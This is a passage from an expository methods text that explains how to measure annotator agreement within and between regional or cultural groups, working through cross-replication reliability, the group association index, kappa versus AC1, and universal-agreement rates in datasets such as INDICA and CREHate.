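cross-replication reliability = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

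The observed disagreement is the share of answer pairs that differ when one person from each group answers the same question. The expected disagreement is the same share when every answer in one group is paired with every answer in the other, regardless of question. A result of 1 means everybody agrees, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose annotators from two regions answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and pairing each answer from one region with each answer to the same question from the other gives 2,500 pairs. If the answers differ in 750 pairs, the observed disagreement is 0.3. If annotators in each region answer yes half the time overall, answers to randomly chosen questions differ half the time, so the expected disagreement is 0.5. The reliability across regions is then 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.40.

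Whether 0.40 is low depends on how well people agree within each region. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the square root of the product of the two within-group reliabilities. If these are 0.5 and 0.6, the normalized figure is

0.40 / √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

The formula adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations between noisy measurements. The normalized figure is roughly the correlation that the two groups' average answers would have if nobody's answers were noisy. If two regions have the same customs, people should agree with those in the other region about as well as with those in their own, and the normalized figure should be close to 1. With the reliabilities in this example, even identical regions would reach only about 0.55 before normalization.

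In the hypothetical version of INDICA used earlier, where any two regional answer keys agreed on 59% of the questions, normalizing recovers that overlap. Two people gave the same answer on 64% of questions if they came from the same region and on 38% if they came from different regions. With open questions and no chance matches, these shares are also the reliabilities, and dividing 0.38 by 0.64 gives 0.59. The calculation uses every question, including those on which a region falls short of four votes, but it assumes that annotators miss the local answer at random. If they instead belong to different communities within the region, the result measures how similar the two regions' mixtures of customs are.

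### Three cities and the same faces

Wong and colleagues tested the measure on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos on the same platform and chose from the same 30 labels or answered "unsure". The table shows four of the labels, with the normalized figures in parentheses.

| | Love | Sadness | Contentment | Awe |
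|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Mexico City | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Within Budapest | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Within Kuala Lumpur | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Mexico City and Budapest | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.27 (0.85) | 0.08 (0.69) |
| Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.60 (0.96) | 0.49 (0.84) | −0.03 (−0.06) | 0.04 (0.21) |
| Budapest and Kuala Lumpur | 0.48 (0.80) | 0.50 (0.85) | −0.01 (−0.03) | 0.06 (0.28) |

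People in all three cities largely agreed on which faces showed love and sadness. The most striking disagreement was over contentment. Raters agreed fairly well within Mexico City (0.45) and even better within Kuala Lumpur (0.64), but agreement between the two cities was no better than chance. A dataset builder who checked only the agreement within each city would have found it acceptable and might have merged the data.

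For awe, agreement between every pair of cities is below 0.1, but the reasons differ. Annotators within Mexico City and within Budapest agreed little with each other, and normalizing for this raises the figure between the two cities to 0.69, so they seem to have had similar but very noisy ideas of awe. Kuala Lumpur's figures stay below 0.3 after normalization, so low internal agreement doesn't explain them.

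Since the videos, platform and labels were the same, Wong and colleagues attribute such differences to the people, though culture may not be the cause. Raters in Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement on all four labels, and on a fifth, contemplation, their agreement was 0.75, compared with 0.05 and 0.12 in the other cities. Perhaps people there share a clear idea of what contemplation looks like. Or perhaps the raters had picked up a convention from each other, a risk Wong and colleagues raise for workers recruited from one place. Five annotators who all attended the same college could similarly create a "regional" custom. A second group from the region, recruited through a different channel, would help distinguish these explanations.

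Normalizing also magnifies errors when internal agreement is low. For contemplation, Mexico City and Budapest have a raw figure of 0.07 and a normalized figure of 0.90. Wong and colleagues attribute the slightly negative values for contentment to estimation error. An error of that size, 0.034, could shift the normalized figure for contemplation to anywhere from about 0.46 to 1.32. They give no confidence intervals, but suggest estimating them by repeatedly resampling the data.

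### The group association index

A builder with many regions may want one figure per region for how much it differs from the rest. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the group association index, which divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone outside it. A value of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a value above 1 means that they agree more with their own group.

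Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement on social media posts that about 4,300 people from 21 countries had rated for offensiveness. The dataset groups these countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every post. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive". They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within groups and cross-replication reliability to measure agreement between groups.

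| Region | Within the region | With other regions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab culture | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere (China and its cultural neighbors) | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

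All the agreement figures are very low, so knowing someone's region does little to predict how they will rate a post. To test whether an index could have arisen by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffled the group labels, so that each rater kept all their answers but received another rater's region, age and gender. They recalculated the index after every shuffle and counted how often it was more extreme than the real one. Many standard tests treat each answer as independent, which is wrong when one person answers dozens of questions. Shuffling labels between raters avoids that assumption because it keeps each person's answers together.

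When a study runs many such tests, some will look significant by luck. With ten pairs of regions and a 5% significance threshold, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The indices for Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe were still significant after the correction. Those for Arab culture, Latin America and Oceania were significant only before it, and those for the remaining two regions were not significant at all.

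INDICA has enough annotators for a test of this kind. Ten annotators from two regions can form two groups of five in 126 ways. If the actual division by region produced less agreement between the groups than any of the other 125, the p-value would be 1/126, or 0.8%. This would show that the two sets of annotators differ, but not that South and East differ more than North and Central. To test that, the builder would have to resample the questions many times and see how often the ranking of the region pairs changes.

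The index is easy to misread because it also rises when a group is more consistent than others. Suppose two groups have the same average views, but one has an internal reliability of 0.36 and the other 0.16. By Wong and colleagues' approximation, the reliability between them is √(0.36 × 0.16) = 0.24. The more consistent group then has an index of 1.5 and the other 0.67.

Raters from the Sinosphere agreed with outsiders less than raters from any other region did. Their index is 1.00 only because they also agreed so little with each other, so it isn't evidence that they judge offense as everyone else does. If raters outside each region agreed among themselves at about 0.107 (close to the figures for all men and all women in the data), the normalized measure would be about 0.84 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 0.89 for North America, 0.90 for the Sinosphere and 0.92 to 0.95 for the other five regions.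 On that rough estimate, the Sinosphere moves from the least distinctive region to the third most distinctive.

A regional index can also hide differences between groups within the region. Within the Sinosphere, raters aged 30 to 50 had an index of 0.41 and those over 50 had 2.23. The second figure may be unreliable because the 104 raters over 50 gave fewer ratings than there were posts, so few posts can have been rated by two of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar split in a smaller American dataset, where 104 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. White raters overall had an index of 0.91, but white men had 1.26 and white women 0.75.

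A group's index can also differ between datasets. Pandita and colleagues calculated the index for Americans judging two collections of online comments. Men had an index of 1.20 on YouTube comments about cable news and 0.91 on posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

More recent uses of the index mostly concern safety ratings. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups that combined gender, age and ethnicity, and had them rate how harmful AI-generated images were. Black raters had the highest index of the five ethnic groups (1.12), and among Black raters aged 18 to 27 it was 1.39. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), White raters agreed with each other slightly more than Black raters did (0.268 against 0.257), but they also agreed more with outsiders (0.252 against 0.230),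 so their index was lower. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports agreement within each group, agreement with outsiders and the index. Regional benchmarks should do the same, since the index alone doesn't show whether a high value comes from strong agreement within the group, weak agreement with outsiders, or both.

### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Cross-replication reliability shares kappa's weakness, described earlier, when one answer dominates: a handful of cases can determine the result.

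Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had this problem when building *XL-SafetyBench*, a test of how well language models handle harmful requests and local taboos in ten countries. Two native speakers per country checked each item against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a scenario sounded natural. On every criterion, both said yes to more than 90% of the items. Average agreement was between 92.7% and 98.1%, but kappa fell toward zero, so Choi and colleagues reported percent agreement instead.

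An invented example with 100 items shows how unstable kappa becomes. The last column gives AC1, a measure the statistician Kilem Gwet designed for lopsided data.

| Both yes | One yes, one no | Both no | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 6 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 94 | 4 | 2 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Each annotator says yes to half of the items they disagree on. If two of those disagreements become items where both say no, kappa rises from worse than chance to a level many researchers call moderate, while AC1 barely changes.

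AC1 differs from kappa only in how it estimates chance agreement. For yes-or-no answers, its estimate is twice the share of yeses times the share of noes, which is small when one answer dominates. In *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), three annotators per language judged whether each of 100 test questions required knowledge of a particular culture. The Danish annotators were unanimous on 84% of the questions, and almost all their answers were yes. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.51), while their AC1 was 0.88. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 86% under kappa and about 14% under AC1.

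The choice of agreement measure can reverse the ranking of two groups. Of the five language groups, the Danish annotators agreed least by kappa, but the Norwegians agreed least by AC1 (0.60) and by unanimity (65% of questions). The Norwegian questions were more mixed, with a majority answering yes to 75 of 100, compared with 97 for the Danish ones. Comparing regions by kappa may therefore measure how varied each region's questions were instead of how well its annotators agreed.

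But AC1 can be high even when annotators are careless. If two people ticked yes at random on 97% of items without reading them, they would agree about 94% of the time and have an AC1 of about 0.94, the same as the annotators in the first row of the table. Their kappa would be about zero, correctly indicating that their answers don't distinguish one item from another. A high AC1 therefore shows that repeating the annotation would probably produce the same labels, while a high kappa shows that annotators agree on which items are the exceptions. For two regions that share most customs, the exceptions may be the interesting part, so listing them and counting how many both regions identify is worthwhile.

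### Matching the measure to the answers

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) sorts agreement measures by the kind of data they suit and recommends reporting a confidence interval with each. Most of the guide concerns agreement within one group, but its distinctions also apply to comparisons between regions.

For open answers like INDICA's, the usual chance correction has almost no effect. It compares answers to different questions, and "silk" as an answer about fabric will never match "Diwali" as an answer about discounts. The expected disagreement is therefore close to 1, and cross-replication reliability is nearly the same as the plain share of matching pairings. The builder can report that share, normalize it by agreement within each region, and analyze the yes-or-no questions separately, since chance agreement matters there. The builder needs to group all the annotators' answers to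 a question under one matching rule, because grouping each region's answers separately could treat the same custom as two different answers.

When every question has its own list of options, the overall frequency of "option B" is meaningless because B stands for something different each time. The matching formula from cultural consensus theory is a simple alternative that assumes guesses are spread evenly over the options. With four options and 70% of pairings matching, it gives (4 × 0.70 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.60. Shared stereotypes would make guesses match more often than the formula assumes, so the correction would be too small.

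A measure of agreement on ratings should treat 4 and 5 as closer than 1 and 5. Weighted kappa does this for two annotators, and Wong and colleagues' formula for cross-replication reliability does it between groups if disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings. Correlation misses a constant gap between regions. If one region rates the politeness of four gestures 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the second region rates every gesture one point higher. The average squared difference is 1 on the same gesture and 3.5 over all pairings, so cross-replication reliability is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Converting ratings to yes or no at a cutoff, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, is easier to explain but discards the size of the difference.

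Builders who want to compare regions by their most popular answers can use voting agreement, another measure in *GRASP*. It takes each group's most common answer to each item and calculates alpha between the two lists. This resembles comparing gold answers, except that it has no threshold and corrects for chance. It can be erratic in small groups. In Pandita and colleagues' YouTube data, Democrats scored 0.148 with other raters when compared as individuals and 0.321 by voting agreement. Democratic women scored slightly higher than Democrats as a whole when compared as individuals (0.161) but much lower by voting agreement (0.085), perhaps because only a few of them rated each comment, so one person could change the most common answer. Voting agreement has the same problem with five annotators per region.

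The way a builder assigns annotators or reports their agreement can make all these comparisons impossible. Altinisik and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.54 for ratings of Arabic responses, but this figure pools annotators from five Arab regions, so it can't show whether people agreed more within a region than between regions. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset about how YouTube comments discuss gender, reports kappa and alpha separately for India, Kenya and Nigeria, but each country has its own 3,200 comments. Measuring agreement between two groups requires items that both have labeled, and measuring the baseline within each group requires at least two people from that group per item. A builder who can't do this for a whole dataset could have every region answer a common subset of the questions.

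## Counting the questions on which every region agrees

A question has universal agreement in INDICA if all five regions have a gold answer and the answers match. Of the 611 questions that Madhusudan and colleagues asked, 132 have a gold answer in every region, and the answers match on 52 of those. Of the other 559 questions, 479 (86%) lack a gold answer in at least one region, and 80 have a gold answer in every region but the answers don't all match.

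A region can lack a gold answer even when its customs don't differ from those of other regions. For example, INDICA asks how people signal without speaking that they are full after a meal. Annotators in the North, East and West agreed that people touch or pat their stomachs, while neither the South nor Central India reached a consensus. The question therefore lacks universal agreement, although no two regions have conflicting gold answers. People in the South may use several gestures, and so may people in the North. Other questions with a missing gold answer do show conflicting customs. For engagement gifts, the gold answer was jewelry in the North, clothing in the East, cash in the West and sweets in Central India, while the South reached no consensus.

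### What 39.4% is a share of

The 52 questions are a very different share of the total depending on the base.

| Base | Questions | Share with universal agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer in all five regions | 132 | 39.4% |
| Gold answer in at least one region | 515 | 10.1% |
| All questions asked | 611 | 8.5% |

Madhusudan and colleagues write in their abstract that "only 39.4% of questions elicit agreement across all five regions". The only question count in the abstract is 515, so a reader would naturally conclude that all five regions agree on about 203 questions, almost four times the real number. They kept this wording in the July 2026 conference version.

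The 39.4% is the right figure for judging how often settled regional customs coincide. The 8.5% is more useful to someone who wants questions with one answer for the whole country, because they would have to write and pay for about 12 questions to get one that qualifies.

Madhusudan and colleagues also report the rate of universal agreement in each domain, but they don't say which set of questions these rates are based on. The rates range from 1.8% to 22.6%. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate in every domain, so the 39.4% must be based on a different set. Multiplying each domain's rate by its number of retained questions gives whole numbers that add up to 52, so the domain rates are based on the 515 retained questions.

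| Domain | Retained questions | Universal agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the high rate for traffic to nationwide standardization and the low rates for festivals and food to strong regional traditions. The gap between traffic and festivals is too large to be chance, but most of the domains in between differ by only a few questions. These explanations are less certain than they sound, because disagreement within regions could also produce a low rate. If only five of the 109 festival questions had a gold answer in every region, two matches would be a rate of 40%,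 about the same as for INDICA as a whole. The paper doesn't report how many questions in each domain had a gold answer in every region. The rule that festival names must match exactly also lowers the festival rate.

The appendix gives a different count, 49 of 106 questions (46%). It seems to cover 508 questions instead of 515, but seven missing questions can't explain why 26 fewer had a gold answer in every region. As shares of all the questions covered, the two counts are much closer, at 9.6% and 10.1%. The share among questions with a gold answer in every region is less stable because there are few such questions, and their number changes whenever one region gains or loses a gold answer. Even if the count of 52 in 132 is exact, a different sample of questions could easily have given anything from 31% to 48%.

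Some individual entries in INDICA also look wrong. All five regions have the same gold answer to who is served food first (elders), and the dataset marks all ten pairs of regions as agreeing, but it doesn't mark the question as having universal agreement. All five also have the gold answer that hosts pick up out-of-town guests from the airport or station, yet the dataset marks the East as disagreeing with three of the other regions. If the total of 52 comes from these entries, it may be slightly too low.

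### How the number of regions matters

A question is more likely to fail as regions are added. Suppose 80% of the people in every region share an answer. By the earlier formula, a four-of-five rule makes that answer gold in any one region 74% of the time. If the regions' annotators are independent random draws, the chance that it becomes gold in all five regions is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of regions and other thresholds.

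| Regions | Three of five | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| 2 | 89% | 54% | 11% |
| 5 | 74% | 22% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 70% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 55% | 5% | under 0.01% |

With five regions, a four-of-five rule misses a custom nearly four times out of five even when 80% of people in every region share it. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest repeating their method in China with six regions. Even if Chinese annotators agreed with each other as much as Indian annotators do, the extra region would lower the number of questions on which every region agrees.

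If the threshold stays at 80%, recruiting more annotators, for a total of 20, lowers the chance of a gold answer in all five regions from 22% to 10%. Requiring 14 of 20 votes instead of 16 raises the chance to 64%.

Whether an answer becomes gold in every region also depends on where the dissenters live. If 20 of INDICA's 25 annotators give the same answer, it qualifies only if the other five come from five different regions. If dissenters were scattered at random, an answer with 20 votes would qualify 6% of the time, one with 22 votes 54%, and one with 23 votes 83%. An answer with fewer than 20 votes cannot qualify. In practice, universal agreement therefore requires near-unanimity across the country.

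In INDICA, each region has a gold answer for between 45% and 58% of the questions asked. If having a gold answer in one region were independent of having one in another, only about 26 questions would have a gold answer in all five. The actual number is 132, another sign that some questions are much easier to agree on than others in every region.

Full agreement also becomes less likely with more regions. Suppose every question has a national answer, and each region independently follows it 83% of the time. All five regions would then follow it on 39% of questions, which is INDICA's rate. With two regions the figure would be 69%, and with ten it would be 16%. INDICA's 39.4% could therefore arise even if each region usually followed a national custom, although Madhusudan and colleagues take it to mean that everyday cultural knowledge in India is "predominantly regional".

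### Could identical regions give the same results?

If five regions had exactly the same customs, and 60% of people in each gave one answer to every question while 40% gave another, any difference between the regions' gold answers would come from the choice of annotators.

In each region, the more common answer becomes gold 34% of the time and the less common one 9% of the time. When a region does have a gold answer, it is therefore the more common one 79% of the time. Two regions with gold answers match with probability

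0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67,

and five match with probability

0.79⁵ + 0.21⁵ ≈ 0.32.

These figures are close to INDICA's, where pairs of regions agree on 60% to 68% of their shared questions and all five regions agree on 39%. These percentages alone don't rule out that the regions are identical.

The number of qualifying questions rules out this simple model. Under the model, each region would have a gold answer on only 42% of questions, so all five would have one on about 8 of the 611 questions (0.42⁵ × 611), but INDICA has 132 such questions.

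Changing the split doesn't make the model fit INDICA's data. If each person gives one answer, identical regions are most likely to produce five gold answers that don't all match when people divide about 72 to 28. Even then, this happens on only about 1.4% of questions, or 8 of the 611, while INDICA has 80 such questions. Because the same 25 people answered every question, chance differences could cluster, but identical regions would still produce 80 or more such questions at most about one time in ten.

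Identical regions can do much better if people give more than one answer. One INDICA question asks what people give a child at its naming ceremony. The gold answer is clothes in the North and East, clothes and gold jewelry in the South, clothes and gold or silver jewelry in the West, and clothes, jewelry and cash in Central India. All five answers include clothes, but the strict matching rule requires identical answers, so the question doesn't have universal agreement.

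Now suppose that everyone in five identical regions mentions clothes and 60% also mention jewelry. Clothes always become a gold answer, and jewelry becomes one in each region 34% of the time. Two regions have exactly the same gold answers 55% of the time, and all five do only 13% of the time. If 92 of the 132 questions worked like this and the other 40 had one answer that everybody gave, all five regions would agree on about 52 questions, and pairs of regions would agree on 69%. These figures are very close to INDICA's results, even though the regions in this example are identical.

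This version is still wrong about India, because in it the regions always share at least one concept. GPT-4o's looser comparison found no shared concept on 31 of 106 questions, and the reviewers didn't overrule any of those results. Bangles and clothes, for example, are plainly different gifts. So some of the differences are real, but the counts can't show how many of the 80 mismatches come from different customs and how many from second answers that just reached the threshold in one region and just missed it in another.

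### Shuffling the annotators

The builders could make identical regions from the real answers instead of inventing them. They would pool the 25 annotators, divide them at random into five groups of five, and recalculate everything as if each group were a region. Each person's answers would stay together, as in the earlier permutation test for two regions. There are about five trillion ways to divide the annotators, so the builders would use a random sample of a few thousand.

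The total number of gold answers, which is 1,630 for the real regions, might be the most useful figure to compare. If region matters, the shuffled groups should have clearly fewer. For example, if each region had its own unanimous answer to a question, the real grouping would give five gold answers, but a shuffled group would have one only if at least four of its members came from the same region, which happens about 1% of the time. If 24 of 25 people gave the same answer wherever they lived, shuffling would change nothing. Comparing totals also avoids having to decide whether one region's "silk" matches another's "silk and cotton".

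The builders could then count the questions on which five shuffled groups have gold answers that don't all match. If there were typically 60, most of INDICA's 80 mismatches would seem to come from small groups and strict matching. If there were only five such questions, regional differences would explain nearly all of the 80.

To run the test, the builders would have to merge all 25 answers to each question under one rule, because INDICA merged answers within each region. They would also need to know which person gave each answer. The dataset contains only gold answers, so other researchers can't run the test. Even if the real groups stood out, the reason could be age or religion instead of geography.

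### Agreement on two-option labels

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison on CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English online posts. Five annotators from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labeled every post as hate or not hate, and each country's majority label became its gold answer. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) did the same with 300 memes, which they translated for annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China.

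| | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries agree | 56.2% | 44% |
| Four agree | 25.5% | 30% |
| Three agree | 18.3% | 26% |
| Agreement between pairs, lowest to highest | 74.0% to 83.7% | 67% to 78% |
| Average for pairs of countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Average for random groups | 81% | 79% |

For the last row, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels per item from all the countries' labels and compared the groups' majority labels. In CREHate, random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, and pairs of countries disagreed on 21.2%. Most of the disagreement between countries would therefore exist even if nationality made no difference.

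Agreement varied widely around this average. Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74.0% of posts, were more than eight standard deviations below the random groups, while Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, were about three standard deviations above them. Lee and colleagues conclude that culture strongly affects what people consider hateful. That is probably right for some pairs, but the test understates the margin of error. The researchers drew new random groups for every post, even though the 1,061 annotators labeled about 37 posts each on average, so one unusually strict person can affect many of a country's labels. They also recruited the Singaporeans and the Americans through different platforms from everyone else, so some of Singapore's difference may come from the kind of people who use its platform.

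Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed and found that the most common reasons were sarcasm and annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain disagreements between those two countries. About 85% of the reasons they gave were plausibly cultural, such as different social norms, while 10% were ambiguity and 5% were language errors. But asking people with ties to both cultures may have encouraged them to look for cultural explanations.

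INDICA's 8.5% is the right figure to compare with CREHate's 56.2%, since both are shares of all the items annotators were asked about. Much of the gap comes from the rules and the answer format, so it doesn't mean that five countries agree about hate speech far more than five Indian regions agree about customs.

In CREHate, every country has a gold answer to every item, because one of two labels always gets at least three of five votes. Suppose people in five identical regions split 60 to 40 on every item. If a simple majority is enough, all five regions have the same gold answer on 15% of items. If four votes are needed, the share falls to 0.4%, because nearly every item lacks a gold answer in at least one region.

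Some agreement is also unavoidable when countries choose between only two labels. If five countries label a post, at least three must give the same label, so at least four of the ten pairs of countries agree. With open answers, all ten pairs can disagree. If every country chose between two labels by tossing a coin, each pair would agree half the time and all five countries would agree 6% of the time. With ten equally likely answers, those figures would be 10% and 0.01%.

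A label also leaves out detail that an open answer would include. Annotators in two countries may both label a post hateful for different reasons, and their labels would still match. When INDICA asks an open question about gifts for new parents, only the East and West agree, which is one pair of regions out of ten. If the question were "Are clothes the most common gift for new parents?", the East and West would say yes and the other three regions would presumably say no. Four pairs would then agree, even though the North, the South and Central India give different gifts.

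## Other ways to identify an answer shared by all groups

If every group must agree on an answer, a single missing vote in one region can disqualify a question. Builders have at least three alternatives. They can ask people directly whether a norm is universal, score each answer by how widely the groups share it, or look for the largest set of people who agree on many questions at once.

The invented answers below show how these methods differ. Five annotators in each of five regions say whether people in their region usually do each thing, and a gold answer requires four of the five to agree.

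| Practice | Annotators who say yes in regions A, B, C, D, E | Total | Universal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering guests a drink | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | yes |
| Taking off shoes at the door | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 20 | no, because Region E's gold answer is "no" |
| Serving older people first | 5, 5, 5, 5, 2 | 22 | no, because Region E has no gold answer |
| Paying women and men equally for equal work | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | no, because no region has a gold answer |

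### Asking whether a norm is universal

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels each of 3,323 norms as either universal or specific to a culture. The initial 4,345 candidates were collected separately for each label. Candidates for the universal label came from human-rights texts, medical ethics standards, values frameworks and existing datasets on ethics and AI safety. Candidates for the specific label came from researchers in the countries concerned and from earlier collections of cultural norms. Three annotators reviewed each candidate, which stayed only if at least two confirmed the proposed label. The final set covers 49 countries.

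The final dataset has 975 universal norms and 2,348 specific ones, which together make up 76.5% of the candidates. The other 1,022 may not all have failed the vote, because Liang and colleagues also merged duplicates. They report 3,323 norms both before and after the merge.

As a check, two annotators labeled 100 of the norms from scratch and reached a kappa of 0.78. The sample was balanced between the two labels, so they must have agreed on about 89 norms. If each pair among three reviewers agreed at that rate, all three would agree about 84% of the time. The original reviewers were unanimous more often, on 93% of the universal norms and at least 98.6% of the specific ones, probably partly because they were confirming a label someone else had proposed.

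Liang and colleagues define a universal norm as one that binds everyone, whatever their culture. Their examples include the ban on torture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A norm can bind people who don't follow it. The declaration also includes equal pay for equal work, so that norm would count as universal even though, in the table, only three annotators in each region say that employers follow it.

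Conversely, an ordinary custom could be labeled specific even if people in every country followed it. For example, "offer guests a drink" would count as specific if a researcher in Kenya submitted it and two reviewers confirmed it as specific. If the reviewers objected, the dataset would drop the norm instead of moving it to the universal stream. The norm could count as universal only if one of that stream's own sources also contained it. A custom shared by four of five regions, such as taking off shoes, fits neither label.

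The way specific norms entered the dataset also makes some language model results hard to interpret. In one test, 21 models classified whether a norm belonged to a country's culture, one country at a time. Models assigned up to 33% of the specific norms to a country other than the one that had supplied them. All 21 did this more often for countries in the same part of the world than for more distant ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of cultural geography is only rough. But Indonesia and Malaysia, for example, may share a custom, in which case the model's answer is right and the gold answer is too narrow. Asking Malaysian annotators about the Indonesian norms would help settle this.

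The results also depend on the wording. When the models had to label each norm on its own, they called at most 7.6% of the specific norms universal, but the share of universal norms they called specific ranged from 0.2% to 70%. The prompt defined a universal norm as one that "applies broadly across most human societies". This definition is closer to what people do than to what they are obliged to do, so the change of definition may explain some of these errors.

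Models that chose the right label could still give a poor answer in conversation. GPT-5.5 wrote statements that misrepresented who a norm applies to, and the models were asked whether each statement was accurate. Excluding one model that often declined to judge, the models accepted the error or added another in 29% to 51% of cases. The six models that had labeled at least 97% of the norms correctly still failed in 40% to 42% of cases.

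A builder can also have a model label the questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mainly from school, professional and licensing exams, and used GPT-5.5 to sort them into four types.

| Type | Example of a subject | Does the correct answer change with the region? |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | a law of physics | no |
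| Region-conditional | the speed limit | yes |
| Region-anchored | a major event in a country's history | no, and sources worldwide record it |
| Region-embedded | a traditional musical instrument | no, but mostly local sources record it |

People who labeled a sample of the questions chose the same type as the model 76% of the time (kappa 0.68). If the sample is typical, a person would disagree with the model's label on roughly 50,000 questions. These figures compare people with a model, so they don't show how often two people would agree.

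A question can be about one region and still have the same correct answer everywhere, as with the musical instrument. INDICA's questions, which begin "In your region", would all be labeled region-conditional, including the 52 on which all five regions agree. The label means only that the answer could vary, so a builder still has to ask people in each region to find out whether it does. Such labels are more useful before a survey, for removing questions that a reference book can answer.

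### Scoring agreement by degree

Polis is an online tool for public consultation, which Taiwan used in deliberations on how to regulate Uber. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, the software sorts participants into two to five groups that tend to vote alike. For each statement, it then estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees:

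(agree votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keep a few votes from producing an estimate of exactly 0 or 1. The software multiplies the groups' estimates together to get a score called group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score should prevent a "tyranny of the majority", since even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low.

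In the invented table, 20 of the 25 annotators say yes about both drinks and shoes. For drinks, every region has four yeses out of five, so the score is

(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.19.

For shoes, four regions are unanimous and the fifth is wholly opposed, so the score is

(6/7)⁴ × (1/7) ≈ 0.08.

A simpler score is the lowest level of agreement in any group. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses it to select statements with broad support. The next table gives both scores for all four practices, along with the strict test and the human-rights criterion.

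| Practice | Universal agreement | Group-informed consensus | Lowest region | In a human-rights text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering guests a drink | yes | 0.19 | 80% | no |
| Taking off shoes | no | 0.08 | 0% | no |
| Serving older people first | no | 0.23 | 40% | no |
| Equal pay | no | 0.06 | 60% | yes |

Serving older people first has the highest group-informed consensus because annotators in the other four regions are unanimous, even though most in Region E say people there don't do it. Any cutoff that accepts drinks, which passes the strict test, would therefore also accept this practice. Shoes has a low score because Region E clearly differs from the other regions, while equal pay has a similar score because every region is divided in the same way. Publishing the five regional figures next to the score would show this difference.

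The score also depends on the number of people per region and the number of regions. Even a unanimous answer scores only 0.46 with five people per region, but it would score 0.95 with 100. If four of five people agree in every region, the score is 0.51 for two regions and 0.03 for ten. Taking the root that matches the number of regions, such as the fifth root for five, removes the effect of the number of regions and gives 0.71 in each case.

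The lowest-region score is closer to the strict test, which passes a yes answer if the lowest region reaches 80%, and it also shows how far a practice fell short. But it tends to be too low when groups are small. If 80% of people in every region share a practice, the lowest score among five groups of five people will average 59%, because at least one group usually happens to include more than its share of dissenters. With ten regions, the average falls to 51%. Group-informed consensus doesn't have this bias, and its average for five regions would still be 0.19.

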